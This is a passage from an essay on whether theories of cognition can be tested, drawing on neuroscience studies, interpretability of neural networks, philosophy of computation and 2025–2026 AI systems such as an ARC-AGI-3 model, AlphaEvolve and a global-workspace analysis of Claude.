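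The theorem shows that if an agent is competent at many long goals, its choices must carry accurate information about how its world works. It doesn't show that the agent ever consults this information. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and every history would pass the test, and the observer could extract the same model from the table. Brooks could therefore say that the model is in the observer's calculation and that the robot merely acts well. But he would have to give up the hope that a robot without an explicit model needn't learn how the world works, which was much of the attraction.

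The theorem is less of a problem for Arjonilla García's position. He wanted an architecture without any *built-in* model, and the theorem allows an agent to acquire its model by trial and error. It also makes his claim that trials are unavoidable without a model more precise, because it defines "model" exactly, in a way that doesn't depend on whether the system needed trials.

Unlike most general claims about intelligent systems, it also defines its subject by competence, which an observer can measure without knowing what is inside. But competence doesn't reveal a system's parts. A robot that generates variants and selects among them, a robot that calculates, and the enormous table would all step left at $r=3$. Someone also has to set the goals, which is possible with a trained program and perhaps with a patient human volunteer, but hardly with a slime mould or Darwinian evolution.

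## Would seeing everything inside a brain or a machine settle the matter?

Arjonilla García expected that looking inside two systems that behave alike but may have different parts would help less than one might hope. He worried that a brain might be so complex that people could still read many conflicting theories into it, even if they could see everything inside.

His own mapping gives some idea of how that could happen. He treated neural modules (groups of neurons that work together) as the variants, attention as the selector, and both recall from memory and plasticity (the brain's capacity to change its connections) as the generator. He admitted that drawing these links took some creativity.

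Suppose we had a complete recording of a woman's brain while she looks for her keys on a cluttered table. When she attends to something shiny, the neurons that respond to it fire more and those that respond to the other objects fire less. A supporter of the three-component theory sees several candidates and a selector that favours one. A supporter of predictive processing, the view that the brain constantly predicts its input and corrects its errors, sees attention amplifying the error signals that the brain treats as most reliable. The two could agree about every number in the recording and still disagree about whether the brain is choosing among candidates or correcting a single estimate.

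It's hard to tell from this example whether the worry is justified, because nobody knows the right reading of the brain. But several researchers have tried the methods of neuroscience on systems whose workings they already knew.

### A chip that engineers understand

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) treated a computer chip as if it were an animal's brain. The chip was the MOS 6502, which ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64 and is virtually identical to the one in an early Atari games console. Another team had dissolved its casing, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how all 3,510 transistors connect. The resulting simulation is accurate enough to run the original Atari games and produces about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second on the state of every transistor and wire.

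The "behaviours" were three games: *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. In one experiment, Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started, much as neurologists study what patients can't do after damage to part of the brain. Disabling 1,565 of the transistors made no difference, disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and disabling any of the remaining 385 stopped one or two. Those 385 belong to simple circuits, such as ones that add two digits, and one game happened to need a circuit that another didn't. Someone who didn't know this might conclude that the chip has transistors specifically for *Donkey Kong*.

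The other methods did little better. A few transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although none of them was directly related to brightness. A statistical method for finding how regions influence each other got some of the connections right, but missed that the accumulator, where the chip holds intermediate results, affects the registers. Another method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns. Some of these closely followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory, which is a real discovery but falls far short of explaining how the chip computes.

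Jonas and Kording grant that a brain isn't a microprocessor, but most of the differences they list should make the chip easier to understand, since it has one type of transistor, no randomness, and no ability to reorganise itself after damage. A better objection is that they only observed the chip while three games were starting up. They themselves think they would have learned more from disabling transistors if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, such as one addition.

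Discovering how a system works is also different from checking a proposal about it. Jonas and Kording started with data and looked for structure, without a theory of the chip. They remark that testing the right structure would be reasonably easy if someone had a way to hypothesise it. An engineer who suspects that some transistors form an adder can feed in 2 and 3 and check whether the output is 5. A general theory of cognition is supposed to supply the hypothesis, so the chip study gives more reason to doubt that a theory will emerge from enough data than to doubt that such a theory can be tested.

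### Mistaking one network for another

Visual neuroscientists often start with hypotheses, which are artificial neural networks proposed as models of the brain. They show the same pictures to a monkey and to several networks, and prefer the network whose internal activity best predicts the recordings from the monkey's neurons. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) found in *System Identification of Neural Systems* that very different networks predict the recordings about equally well. Outside V1, the first visual area of the cortex, the scores had a standard deviation of less than 0.03, on a scale where 1 is a perfect correlation.

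The networks may be equally good models, or the comparison may be unable to tell them apart. To find out, Han and colleagues replaced the monkey with a known network. They used six designs: three convolutional networks, which look for the same local features all over a picture; a recurrent network, whose connections form loops; a transformer, which can relate any part of the picture to any other; and a "mixer", which alternates between combining information across patches of the picture and combining features within each patch. They treated each design in turn as the unknown system. The candidates included a copy of the same design, usually trained from a different random start, which a reliable method should identify as the best match.

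The correct design won for most layers. But when each unit's activity was predicted by linear regression, the standard method, the wrong design won for several layers of three of the networks. For example, some layers of ResNet18, a network without loops, matched the recurrent network best. A neuroscientist who got this result from a brain might conclude that loops are important for vision, and other researchers had already used scores of this kind to argue that.

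A second method, which compares how similarly two networks group the pictures, identified the right design every time, though sometimes by a small margin. The margins grew when Han and colleagues used every unit in the target network instead of a sample of 3,000. Even that sample covers more of a network than experimenters usually record from a brain. They estimate that V1 in primates has about 35 million neurons, and that experimenters typically record from a few hundred sites across several visual areas. The same coverage of a network would be between 1 and 200 units per layer.

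In practice no candidate will be an exact copy of the brain, so a more realistic test is whether the method identifies the right kind of network. Han and colleagues compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with three targets that weren't among the candidates. With the second method, the two kinds didn't differ significantly in how well they matched seven layers of a convolutional target and seven layers of a transformer target. A researcher who tried only a few candidates could easily have picked the wrong kind.

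More recording sites and more natural pictures improved the results, so a shortage of data explains part of this problem, but not all of it. AlexNet, one of the convolutional networks, predicted the monkey's neurons about as well as it predicted another AlexNet. When a wrong model scores as high as an exact copy would, a better score can't show that a model is right. Han and colleagues suggest choosing pictures on which the designs should disagree. For example, a network that only combines neighbouring parts of a picture shouldn't respond to a relation between opposite corners, but a densely connected one can.

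### Different circuits with the same rhythm

In the examples so far, the methods sometimes missed the one right answer, but in biology the right answer may differ from animal to animal. The standard example is a small group of neurons that controls the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. These neurons fire in bursts in a fixed order, a repeating pattern that biologists call the *pyloric rhythm*.

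In 2004, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of this circuit. The versions differed in the properties of the cells and in the strengths of the synapses, the connections through which one neuron affects another. About 450,000 of them produced a rhythm within the range seen in real animals. Some of these had almost indistinguishable activity but very different settings. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* reports a similar result for a different model of the circuit. Even among versions of that model with similar timing, seven of the 15 settings ranged over more than 94 percent of the values allowed.

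Biologists call this *degeneracy*, meaning that structurally different mechanisms produce the same result. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* gives the genetic code as the classic case, since several three-letter "words" of DNA stand for the same amino acid. It adds that recordings from real animals agree with the models, because animals with the same rhythm differ in the circuits that produce it.

This differs from the underdetermination in the behavioural examples. If two theories disagree about one crab, at most one of them is right, and a better look inside the crab may tell us which. But when two crabs produce the rhythm with different settings, both descriptions are true, and no further measurement will make them agree. In the models, the researchers had chosen every setting themselves, so there was nothing left to find out.

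The reason is that a circuit has many more settings than its rhythm has features. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* explains degeneracy in this way and points out that disturbing the circuits can reveal the hidden differences. A toy example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose the speed of a rhythm is

$$R=a+b$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the contributions of two types of ion channel, the pores that let electric charge into and out of a cell. One crab has $a=3$ and $b=7$, and another has $a=8$ and $b=2$. Both have a rhythm of 10. A drug that blocks the first type of channel slows one crab to 7 and the other to 2.

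Real circuits behave this way. According to *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability*, the relevant properties can vary several-fold among circuits with nearly identical activity, but at extreme temperatures the pyloric circuits break down differently from one animal to the next. Observing the rhythm only at a comfortable temperature therefore misses differences that heating reveals.

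Degeneracy makes it risky to generalise from one brain, however well we know it. If two crabs don't make the same simple rhythm in the same way, two people probably don't solve the same puzzle with the same settings. A general theory has to describe systems coarsely enough for such differences not to matter. For example, it may be true of all the crabs that some cells set the pace and others follow, but any exact value of $a$ will be wrong for most of them. The three-component theory is coarser still, which protects it from this kind of variety but leaves more room for interpretation when somebody tries to find its parts.

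It helps to report every combination of settings that fits the data, not just the best one. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* describes a method that estimates this range for a model of the crab circuit with 31 settings. If a feature appears throughout the range, we can be fairly confident of it without knowing the exact settings.

### Maps of whole brains

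Neuroscientists have had a complete wiring map, or *connectome*, of the 302-neuron worm *C. elegans* since 1986, when John White and colleagues published it. In October 2024, the FlyWire consortium published a map of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. A year later, another team released a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, with more than 160,000 neurons.

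Researchers have mapped only samples of mammal brains. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. Before slicing the tissue, the team recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos, so the map shows both how neurons connect and what many of them respond to. A whole mouse brain is about 500 times as large. The most detailed map of human brain tissue, from 2024, also covers about a cubic millimetre, or roughly a millionth of the brain.

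A map of this sort shows that two neurons touch and how large the contact is, but not directly how strongly one affects the other at a given moment. It doesn't show which ion channels each cell has, and the crab models suggest that these matter a great deal. It also leaves out chemicals that drift between cells without passing through a synapse. Jonas and Kording could turn the chip's wiring into an exact simulation because transistors, unlike neurons, all respond to their inputs in the same known way.

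Francesco Randi and colleagues activated the worm's neurons one at a time with light and watched which others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often didn't travel as expected from the wiring map, partly because neurons also influenced each other through chemicals released outside synapses. This measurement came more than 35 years after the worm's wiring map, which suggests that the maps of flies and mice are still far from a full account.

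In 2025, Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied mathematically how well a network's wiring predicts its activity. They built an artificial "student" network with the same wiring as a "teacher" network but unknown cell properties, and trained it to reproduce the teacher's activity. The shared wiring alone often did little to determine how the student's neurons behaved. But when they trained the student on recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, the activity of the rest usually matched as well.

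Wiring alone can sometimes predict a surprising amount. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated the whole fly brain from its connectome, using the same simple equation for every neuron. When they switched on the simulated taste neurons for sugar, the model correctly predicted other neurons that respond to sugar and neurons that a fly needs in order to start feeding. But the route from taste to feeding is short and fairly direct. Nobody knows whether the same approach would work for a fly that has to find something new to do, the sort of case the three-component theory is about.

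### A network with nothing hidden

In an artificial neural network, every connection strength is a number in a file. Researchers can record every unit, change anything, and start again from the same state, so a failure to understand the network can't be blamed on missing data, such as unmeasured ion channels in a brain. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough for a computer to list the possible explanations, and tested whether only one would pass the usual tests.

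One of their networks computes *exclusive or*, or XOR. It gets two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, and has to output 1 when exactly one of them is 1. There are several ways to do this. One algorithm checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether they are not both 1, then requires both answers to be yes. Another checks for "A but not B" and for "B but not A", then requires one yes:

| A | B | XOR | At least one | Not both | A but not B | B but not A |
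|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Although the intermediate steps differ, looking at the network's inner units doesn't show which algorithm it uses, because the units don't contain zeros and ones. Suppose one of them has the values 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9 for the four rows of the table. If we count everything above 0.25 as a 1, the unit computes "at least one". If we count only values above 0.7, it computes "both". The choice of threshold is part of the mapping, and nothing in the unit determines where to put it.

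A mapping has to pass a consistency test. Let $h$ be the state of some units, $F$ what the network does to that state next, $\tau$ the mapping from the network's states to the algorithm's, and $A$ the algorithm's next step. The requirement is

$$\tau\bigl(F(h)\bigr)=A\bigl(\tau(h)\bigr)$$

In words, letting the network run and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then running the algorithm.

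Méloux and colleagues first looked for parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly when everything else is removed. They found 85 such *circuits*. They then counted how many ways of reading each circuit's units as logic gates pass the consistency test. The average was about 536, which gives more than 45,000 explanations of a network with two hidden layers of three units each.

They also tried a stricter test using *interchange interventions*. Suppose that, under the mapping, certain units hold the answer to "at least one?". The experimenter runs the network on the inputs 0 and 0, but replaces the values of those units with the ones they have when the inputs are 1 and 0. If the network really uses the first algorithm, it should now compute that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, so its output should change from 0 to 1. A mapping gets a perfect score if every swap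 has the effect it would have in the algorithm. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms this way and found 159 mappings with perfect scores, including some for each algorithm.

These totals make the disagreement look somewhat larger than it is. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they contain the same algorithm and only locate it in different units, a difference that may not matter to someone who only wants to know the algorithm. But the algorithm wasn't unique either, and keeping only the simplest explanations still left more than one. As the networks grew from two to five units per hidden layer, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 by the first procedure and from 8 to 3,700 by the second.

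More encouragingly, training networks to compute several logic gates at once significantly reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. Presumably a network with more to compute has fewer spare parts that can fit any explanation. This is a reason to study a system while it does many different things, which the experiment with three games starting up didn't do.

A general theory doesn't need the explanation to be unique. It matters which of the 45,000 readings of a system is right only if some contain a selector and others don't. Someone testing a general theory on a transparent system should therefore look for what all the acceptable readings have in common. A computer can list the readings of a small network, but nobody can list those of a brain or a large language model.

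### Can a rock follow an algorithm?

The number of acceptable readings depends on which mappings we allow. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that if we allow any mapping, every ordinary object carries out every computation of a certain simple kind. His argument applies equally well to the three-component theory.

Take a rock warming up in the morning sun. Its temperature rises by a tenth of a degree every minute, from 15.0 to 15.7 degrees. Now define the four steps of the theory's cycle like this:

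| Temperature of the rock | Step |
|---|---|
| 15.0 or 15.4 | Generate |
| 15.1 or 15.5 | Express |
| 15.2 or 15.6 | Measure |
| 15.3 or 15.7 | Select |

Under this mapping, over seven minutes the rock goes through the steps generate, express, measure and select, and then repeats them. The mapping passes the consistency test for every state the rock was actually in. The mapping is still absurd, and the question is exactly what is wrong with it.

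David Chalmers gave the best-known answer in a 1996 paper, *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* An algorithm also determines what would have happened in other circumstances, so on Chalmers's account a system carries out a computation only if its states would have followed each other correctly in those circumstances too. If the ball in the earlier example had landed somewhere else, the robot would have kept a different speed. The rock has nothing corresponding to a different landing, and it would have gone on warming up wherever the ball landed.

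Chalmers noticed that this isn't quite enough for computations that take no input. If the rock has a clock that counts the steps and a dial whose positions represent different starting states, somebody can write down in advance which combination of dial position and time stands for which state of the algorithm. The mapping will be correct for every starting state, but whoever wrote the list did all the computing. He therefore added that the states of a computation must have parts, and that each part must correspond to a separate part of the physical system. A robot that stores three speeds has three places in its memory, and an experimenter can change one without touching the others, whereas a clock with a dial has no separate part for each speed.

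Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how artificial networks compute, have adopted much of this requirement, though perhaps without Putnam's problem in mind. In an interchange intervention, they put a network into a state that wouldn't otherwise have occurred and check what follows. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), by Denis Sutter and colleagues, shows that Putnam's problem still arises even with this test if the mapping can be as complicated as we like.

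Most work of this kind assumes that networks store information *linearly*, which roughly means that a quantity in the algorithm corresponds to a direction in the space of the units' values. The definition of a correct mapping doesn't require this. Sutter and colleagues prove, under assumptions they consider reasonable, that without this restriction any algorithm maps onto any network, so we learn nothing from finding a mapping. When they tested flexible mappings on untrained networks with random connection strengths, more than 80 percent of interventions had the result the algorithm predicted.

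Roughly, if the units still contain all the information about the input, a sufficiently powerful mapping can read the input from them, run the algorithm itself, and find values for the units that make the network produce the right output. This is a bit like testing whether a stranger speaks Japanese through an interpreter who answers the questions herself.

But allowing only linear mappings has a drawback too. If a network stores something non-linearly, the restricted method will miss it, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that it isn't there. This is the dilemma in the title. In terms of Duhem's problem, "this system stores its information linearly" is an auxiliary assumption, and a failure to find a selector could mean that the assumption is false.

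### Which mappings make the evidence informative?

A mapping shouldn't itself be able to do the computation it is used to find. Requiring the mapping to be linear is one way to ensure this, but other limits would work too. We can test whether a limit is tight enough by applying the same procedure to a system that we know lacks the mechanism. If the procedure finds a selector in the brain but also in a random network or a warming rock, the finding is very weak evidence. The networks with random connections were a control of this kind. Arjonilla García's mapping of the brain had no such control, so we don't know how many other organs would also appear to contain a substrate, a generator and a selector if we interpreted them as freely.

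As with behavioural data, it helps to fix the mapping beforehand and test it in new situations. Atticus Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard argued in 2025 that questions about which computation a system carries out are best approached this way, through prediction and generalisation. The new situations have to be different enough, because a mapping that has itself learned the algorithm will also work on more cases of the same sort. Anyone who explains only part of a system should also show that the remaining parts make no difference. Méloux and colleagues recommend this for neural networks, where a circuit may be able to compute XOR by itself even though the full network uses other units to do it.

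Chalmers's demand for separate parts is probably the most useful one for the three-component theory. The variants, the generator and the selector are supposed to be different things, and if they are, it should be possible to change one without changing the others.

Intervening on a system provides evidence that no amount of watching can, because experimenters can check the consistency equation for states they choose, not just those that happen to occur. They can choose states in which one of two causes that normally occur together is present without the other. If two parts of a system are always active at the same time, one may drive the other or something else may drive both, and the recording may look the same either way.

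In the 1990s, for example, Wolfram Schultz and others found that certain dopamine neurons fire when an animal gets a better reward than it expected, as they should if they signal errors in prediction. But neurons can fire during surprises without causing the animal to learn. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues trained rats to expect sugar after one cue, then added a second cue. Rats normally learn little about the second cue because the sugar no longer surprises them. When the researchers used light to activate the dopamine neurons as the sugar arrived, the rats did learn about the second cue. The result supports the claim that these neurons cause learning, and the experiment required neither a connectome nor a recording of the rest of the brain.

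A similar intervention would separate the two robots from the first example. Suppose an engineer can open both and finds where each one stores how far a throw at 5 m/s missed the bucket. She changes the stored miss from about 1.5 metres to 9. The selecting robot has also tried 3 and 8 m/s, with misses of 3.1 and 2.5 metres, so it now keeps 8 instead of 5. The correcting robot adds 0.9 m/s for every missing metre, and throws next at

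$$5+0.9\times 9=13.1\ \text{m/s}$$

which sends the ball more than 17 metres. If she writes in 90 metres instead of 9, the selecting robot still keeps 8 m/s, because it uses the number only to rank what it has tried. The correcting robot's next speed rises to 86 m/s.

This works because the engineer knows where each robot stores its misses and can check by changing the number and seeing what happens. To do the same with a brain, an experimenter would have to say which neurons hold the candidates and which signals rank them before disturbing any of them. Arjonilla García's mapping of modules, plasticity and attention isn't specific enough for that, since each of the three terms covers a large part of the brain. If the experimenter silenced the favoured module and a runner-up that was already active took over, that would be evidence for selection among variants, though only for that person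 and that task. If no runner-up took over, a defender of the theory could still say the experimenter had silenced the wrong module.

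## Have artificial systems supplied the missing test?

An experimenter can read and change every number in an artificial system, so she doesn't have to guess which neurons to silence. In 2015, however, Arjonilla García saw no artificial system that could serve as a proper test. He wrote that confirming his theory would require a truly cognitive machine, which couldn't be built without a valid theory of cognition, and that nobody would need the theory once the machine existed.

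It seems possible to build a cognitive machine without a theory of cognition, and if it is, the deadlock does not hold. Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot explained what limits the efficiency of such engines. Evolution produced brains without any theory. Under the three-component theory, someone who has a goal but no model must proceed by trial and error, which explains how this can happen. Engineers without a theory of cognition can try many designs and keep the ones that work, and much research on neural networks since 2015 fits this description.

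Carnot's work also suggests that a theory can still be needed after the machine exists. The limit he found applies to every heat engine, including ones nobody had built yet. A general theory of cognition would cover brains and slime moulds as well as artificial systems. It could also help people understand those artificial systems, and in 2026 researchers used a theory of the human brain to decide what to look for inside a working language model.

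### The verdicts of 2015

Arjonilla García wrote that neural networks "can hardly be regarded as cognitive systems". His reason was that training follows a single path and tests no alternatives. In the usual method, *gradient descent*, each step changes the network's connection strengths $w$ according to

$$w_{\text{new}}=w-\eta\,\nabla L(w)$$

where $L$ measures the network's error, $\nabla L$ is the direction in which the error grows fastest, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. There is one current network and one correction, much as with the robot that measures its miss and adjusts its next throw. Engineers do often train several versions and keep the best, but in that case the engineers are the selector.

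He found genetic algorithms more promising. These programs keep a population of candidate solutions, alter and recombine them, and discard the poor ones, so they have all three components. But he complained that they were too inefficient.

He was right about that, at least for large networks. For a small step of a given length, the improvement depends on the angle between the step and the best direction. If a network has $n$ connection strengths and we try a random change and its exact opposite, the better of the two achieves on average a fraction

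$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}$$

of what a gradient step of the same length would. For a million connections, which is very few by current standards, that is about 0.08 percent.

But the theory's definition of a cognitive system sets no requirement for efficiency. If genetic algorithms have a substrate, a generator and a selector and still can't do what cognitive systems do, then those three components aren't enough, and the theory has to specify how good the generator must be. Arjonilla García treated the problem as a shortcoming of the algorithms, but it could equally be a shortcoming of the theory.

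The two methods then fared almost the opposite of how his verdicts suggest they would. Neural networks became the basis of the most capable AI systems, while genetic algorithms mostly remained a tool for particular design problems. This doesn't strictly contradict the theory, which doesn't predict which kind of program will score best. Still, someone who had used the theory in 2015 to choose what to work on would probably have chosen badly.

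### What neural networks could do by 2026

The most relevant recent evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and what counts as winning by playing. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, gives two very different best scores for the language model on games that aren't public, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent.

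The difference lies in the *harness*, the software that shows the game to the model, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember. In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra can take into later turns only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness also preserves its hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations. Astra can run with different amounts of reasoning, and the harness mattered more than the amount:

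| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with preserved reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI had already complained about the standard harness. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says the company was puzzled by the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which by OpenAI's account had settled the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing mathematical problem. With the two settings on, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

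The technology news site TNW took the other side in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. It pointed out that many people had compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although the scores came from different harnesses, and admitted that its own coverage had done the same.

Both scores are legitimate, but they measure different things. A person solving a long puzzle from her notes alone will do worse than one who also remembers her reasoning. The standard harness is better for comparing models, while the other gives a better idea of what Astra can do when its memory works as its makers intended.

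Voudouris and colleagues describe a similar case in which language models did badly at sums with large numbers, often because of how they split the digits into chunks. A low score can therefore reflect the test as much as the system. High scores can mislead too. Voudouris and colleagues also mention networks that recognise objects in pictures very accurately until someone makes changes too small for a human to notice.

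ARC Prize regards Astra as a major advance but does not claim that its score of 99.9 percent shows general intelligence. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, whereas its games have fixed rules and definite goals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also reports a score of 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems. That score is impressive, but such problems are also well defined.

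A theory of cognition doesn't depend on the outcome of this dispute. A slime mould may be a counterexample to such a theory even though nobody thinks it has general intelligence. It matters more whether Astra devises new methods, because that is what Arjonilla García meant by cognition.

The AI system Astra provides some evidence. According to ARC Prize, Astra invented a compact notation for the games, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a planned sequence of changes. In the harness that preserved its reasoning, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected even successful AI systems to need much more exploration than people.

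In another setup, Astra could write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, added one for combat and one for moving patrols, and wrote a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. Arjonilla García had complained that no technology could solve challenges its makers had not expected. OpenAI knew what kind of game to expect, but Astra still had to work out the individual games for itself.

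### Three ways to interpret the results

Astra's ability to solve unfamiliar problems would refute the three-component theory if Astra had no selector. A critic could argue that it has none because it is based on a neural network, and neural networks learn along a single path. But OpenAI says that Astra draws on work in reinforcement learning as well as in pre-training, the initial stage of learning to predict data. In *reinforcement learning*, a model makes attempts and receives rewards for the good ones, which looks a lot like testing alternatives. So the 2015 verdict described the networks of its time reasonably well but doesn't describe Astra.

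The critic would have a stronger case with a network that had learned only by gradient descent from a fixed set of examples and then devised a new method without trying out alternatives. Her opponents would also need to agree beforehand that devising such a method makes a system cognitive, whether or not the system used trials to do it.

A defender could reply that Astra is intelligent but not cognitive. On this view, training gave Astra a very general procedure for investigating games, and it just runs that procedure on each new game. A defender could say the same of the ball-throwing robot. But a mathematician also looks for proofs by running procedures she learned at university. If her new proof shows cognition, the defender needs to explain why Astra's programs don't.

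Another problem with the reply is that it removes the most capable machines from the theory's evidence, so Arjonilla García would again be waiting for a truly cognitive machine. A sharp fall in performance on games unlike anything in the training data, such as games whose rules keep changing, would support the reply. So would the discovery that Astra's apparent inventions were copies. OpenAI's claim about the cycle double cover conjecture, if correct, would count against the reply, because a model can't copy a complete proof that nobody has found, although it can combine existing ideas.

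The defender could also accept that Astra is cognitive and propose a new mapping. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word, and usually draws one at random. This sampling could be the generator, reward could be the selector, and the network and the text it has produced so far could be the substrate.

There is a good mathematical argument for this mapping. In one common form of reinforcement learning, the model earns rewards but pays a penalty for moving too far from its previous behaviour. If it previously gave answer $x$ with probability $p(x)$, and the answer earns the reward $R(x)$, the best compromise is

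$$p'(x)=\frac{p(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta}}{\sum_y p(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model solves a problem on one attempt in ten, a correct solution earns 1 and an incorrect one 0, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The correct solutions get a weight of $e^2\approx7.4$, so their share rises from 10 percent to about 45 percent.

This is the replicator equation again, with $e^{R/\beta}$ as the fitness, so the resemblance to natural selection is exact for this ideal solution, though real training only approximates it. Tomasz Korbak, Ethan Perez and Christopher Buckley pointed out in 2022 that the solution is also a form of Bayesian updating. But the replicator equation describes savings accounts as well, so fitting it is not enough to establish that rewarded sampling is cognition.

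The new mapping also has a timing problem. A language model's connection strengths normally stay the same while people use it, so selection by the rewards that shaped Astra happens before it sees a new game. If working out the new game is cognition, there has to be a selector at work during the game too. That selector could be in Astra's reasoning, if Astra considers several plans and rejects all but one. Outsiders can't check this in the harness where Astra did best, because the preserved reasoning is hidden even from ARC Prize.

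OpenAI could check this by removing the randomness, so that Astra always chooses the most probable token. If Astra still solved new games equally well, random sampling couldn't be the generator that the theory requires. Astra might still propose one plan after another without any randomness, so the experimenters would also have to read its reasoning, count the rejected plans, and measure its score when it has to carry out its first plan each time. A large drop in the score would favour the new mapping, especially if the rejected plans were usually the worse ones.

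Astra's self-written programs are less useful for testing the theory than they seem. Some search through possible moves and keep a good one, exactly as the theory describes. But a person can write a search program without their own mind working that way, and Astra also did very well in a harness where it couldn't run code.

### AlphaEvolve

Some systems have a generator and a selector because engineers built them in. Alexander Novikov, Ngân Vũ and colleagues at Google DeepMind described one such system in *AlphaEvolve* (2025). The user supplies a program to improve and an automatic way of scoring it. AlphaEvolve picks earlier programs from a database and shows them to language models, which propose changes to the code. It then runs the new programs, scores them and stores the promising ones for later rounds.

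One of AlphaEvolve's results was a procedure for multiplying two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen had found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with 7 multiplications instead of the usual 8. Applying his method twice handles the four-by-four case with $7\times7=49$ multiplications. AlphaEvolve's procedure needs 48, and it looks like a new method.

AlphaEvolve could be the theory's best case. A genetic algorithm was too inefficient because most of its random changes to a program were useless, whereas a language model proposes changes with a decent chance of working. Arjonilla García had said that generators use heuristics, and here a better heuristic made the search efficient enough. One could also apply his distinction between cognition and intelligence by saying that the language model is merely intelligent and the complete loop is cognitive.

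AlphaEvolve has a generator and a selector because its engineers copied that loop from evolution, so finding them there doesn't test the theory. Like evolution, AlphaEvolve can't show that every cognitive system needs this arrangement.

In one comparison, Novikov and colleagues kept giving the language models the original program instead of letting them build on earlier successes, and the results got worse on both problems they tried. This is better evidence than a mapping because the selected programs made a measurable difference, but it covers only two problems and the language models of 2025. A stronger model might have less need to build on earlier successes. The claim that selection is necessary would become more credible if the full system kept its advantage as the models improved, with the same number of attempts on each side. If the advantage disappeared, a defender of the claim would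 have to look for another selector inside the language model.

It is also unclear what counts as part of AlphaEvolve. People choose the problem and write the scoring program, so part of the selector comes from outside. If the language model inside the loop is also cognitive, then one cognitive system is the generator within another. The theory allows this, but the loop then explains nothing about how the language model works.

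### Looking for a human workspace in a language model

The most direct comparison so far between a theory of the human mind and the inside of an AI system involves a different theory, *global workspace theory*, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. According to this theory, many specialised processes run in the brain at once without our awareness. We become conscious of a piece of information when it enters a shared workspace from which the other processes can read it. The theory concerns consciousness in the functional sense of having information available for speech, reasoning and control. It doesn't claim to describe all cognition.

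Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Claude, a family of language models made by their employer, Anthropic. They started from the idea that people can report what is in their workspace, so they looked for internal states that make a model more likely to say a particular word at some point, whether or not it is about to say it.

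A language model processes each token through a series of layers. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the list of numbers that represents position $t$ after layer $\ell$. The researchers calculated how a small change to this list would affect the final layer at the same position or a later one, and averaged the answer over positions in a thousand texts:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

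Multiplying a state by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's ordinary output step gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the state generally makes the model more likely to say. The averaging removes most effects specific to one text. Gurnee and colleagues call this tool the *Jacobian lens*, after the mathematical name for such a table of derivatives. Each token has its own direction in the model's states, and the *J-space* contains the states that combine a small number of these directions.

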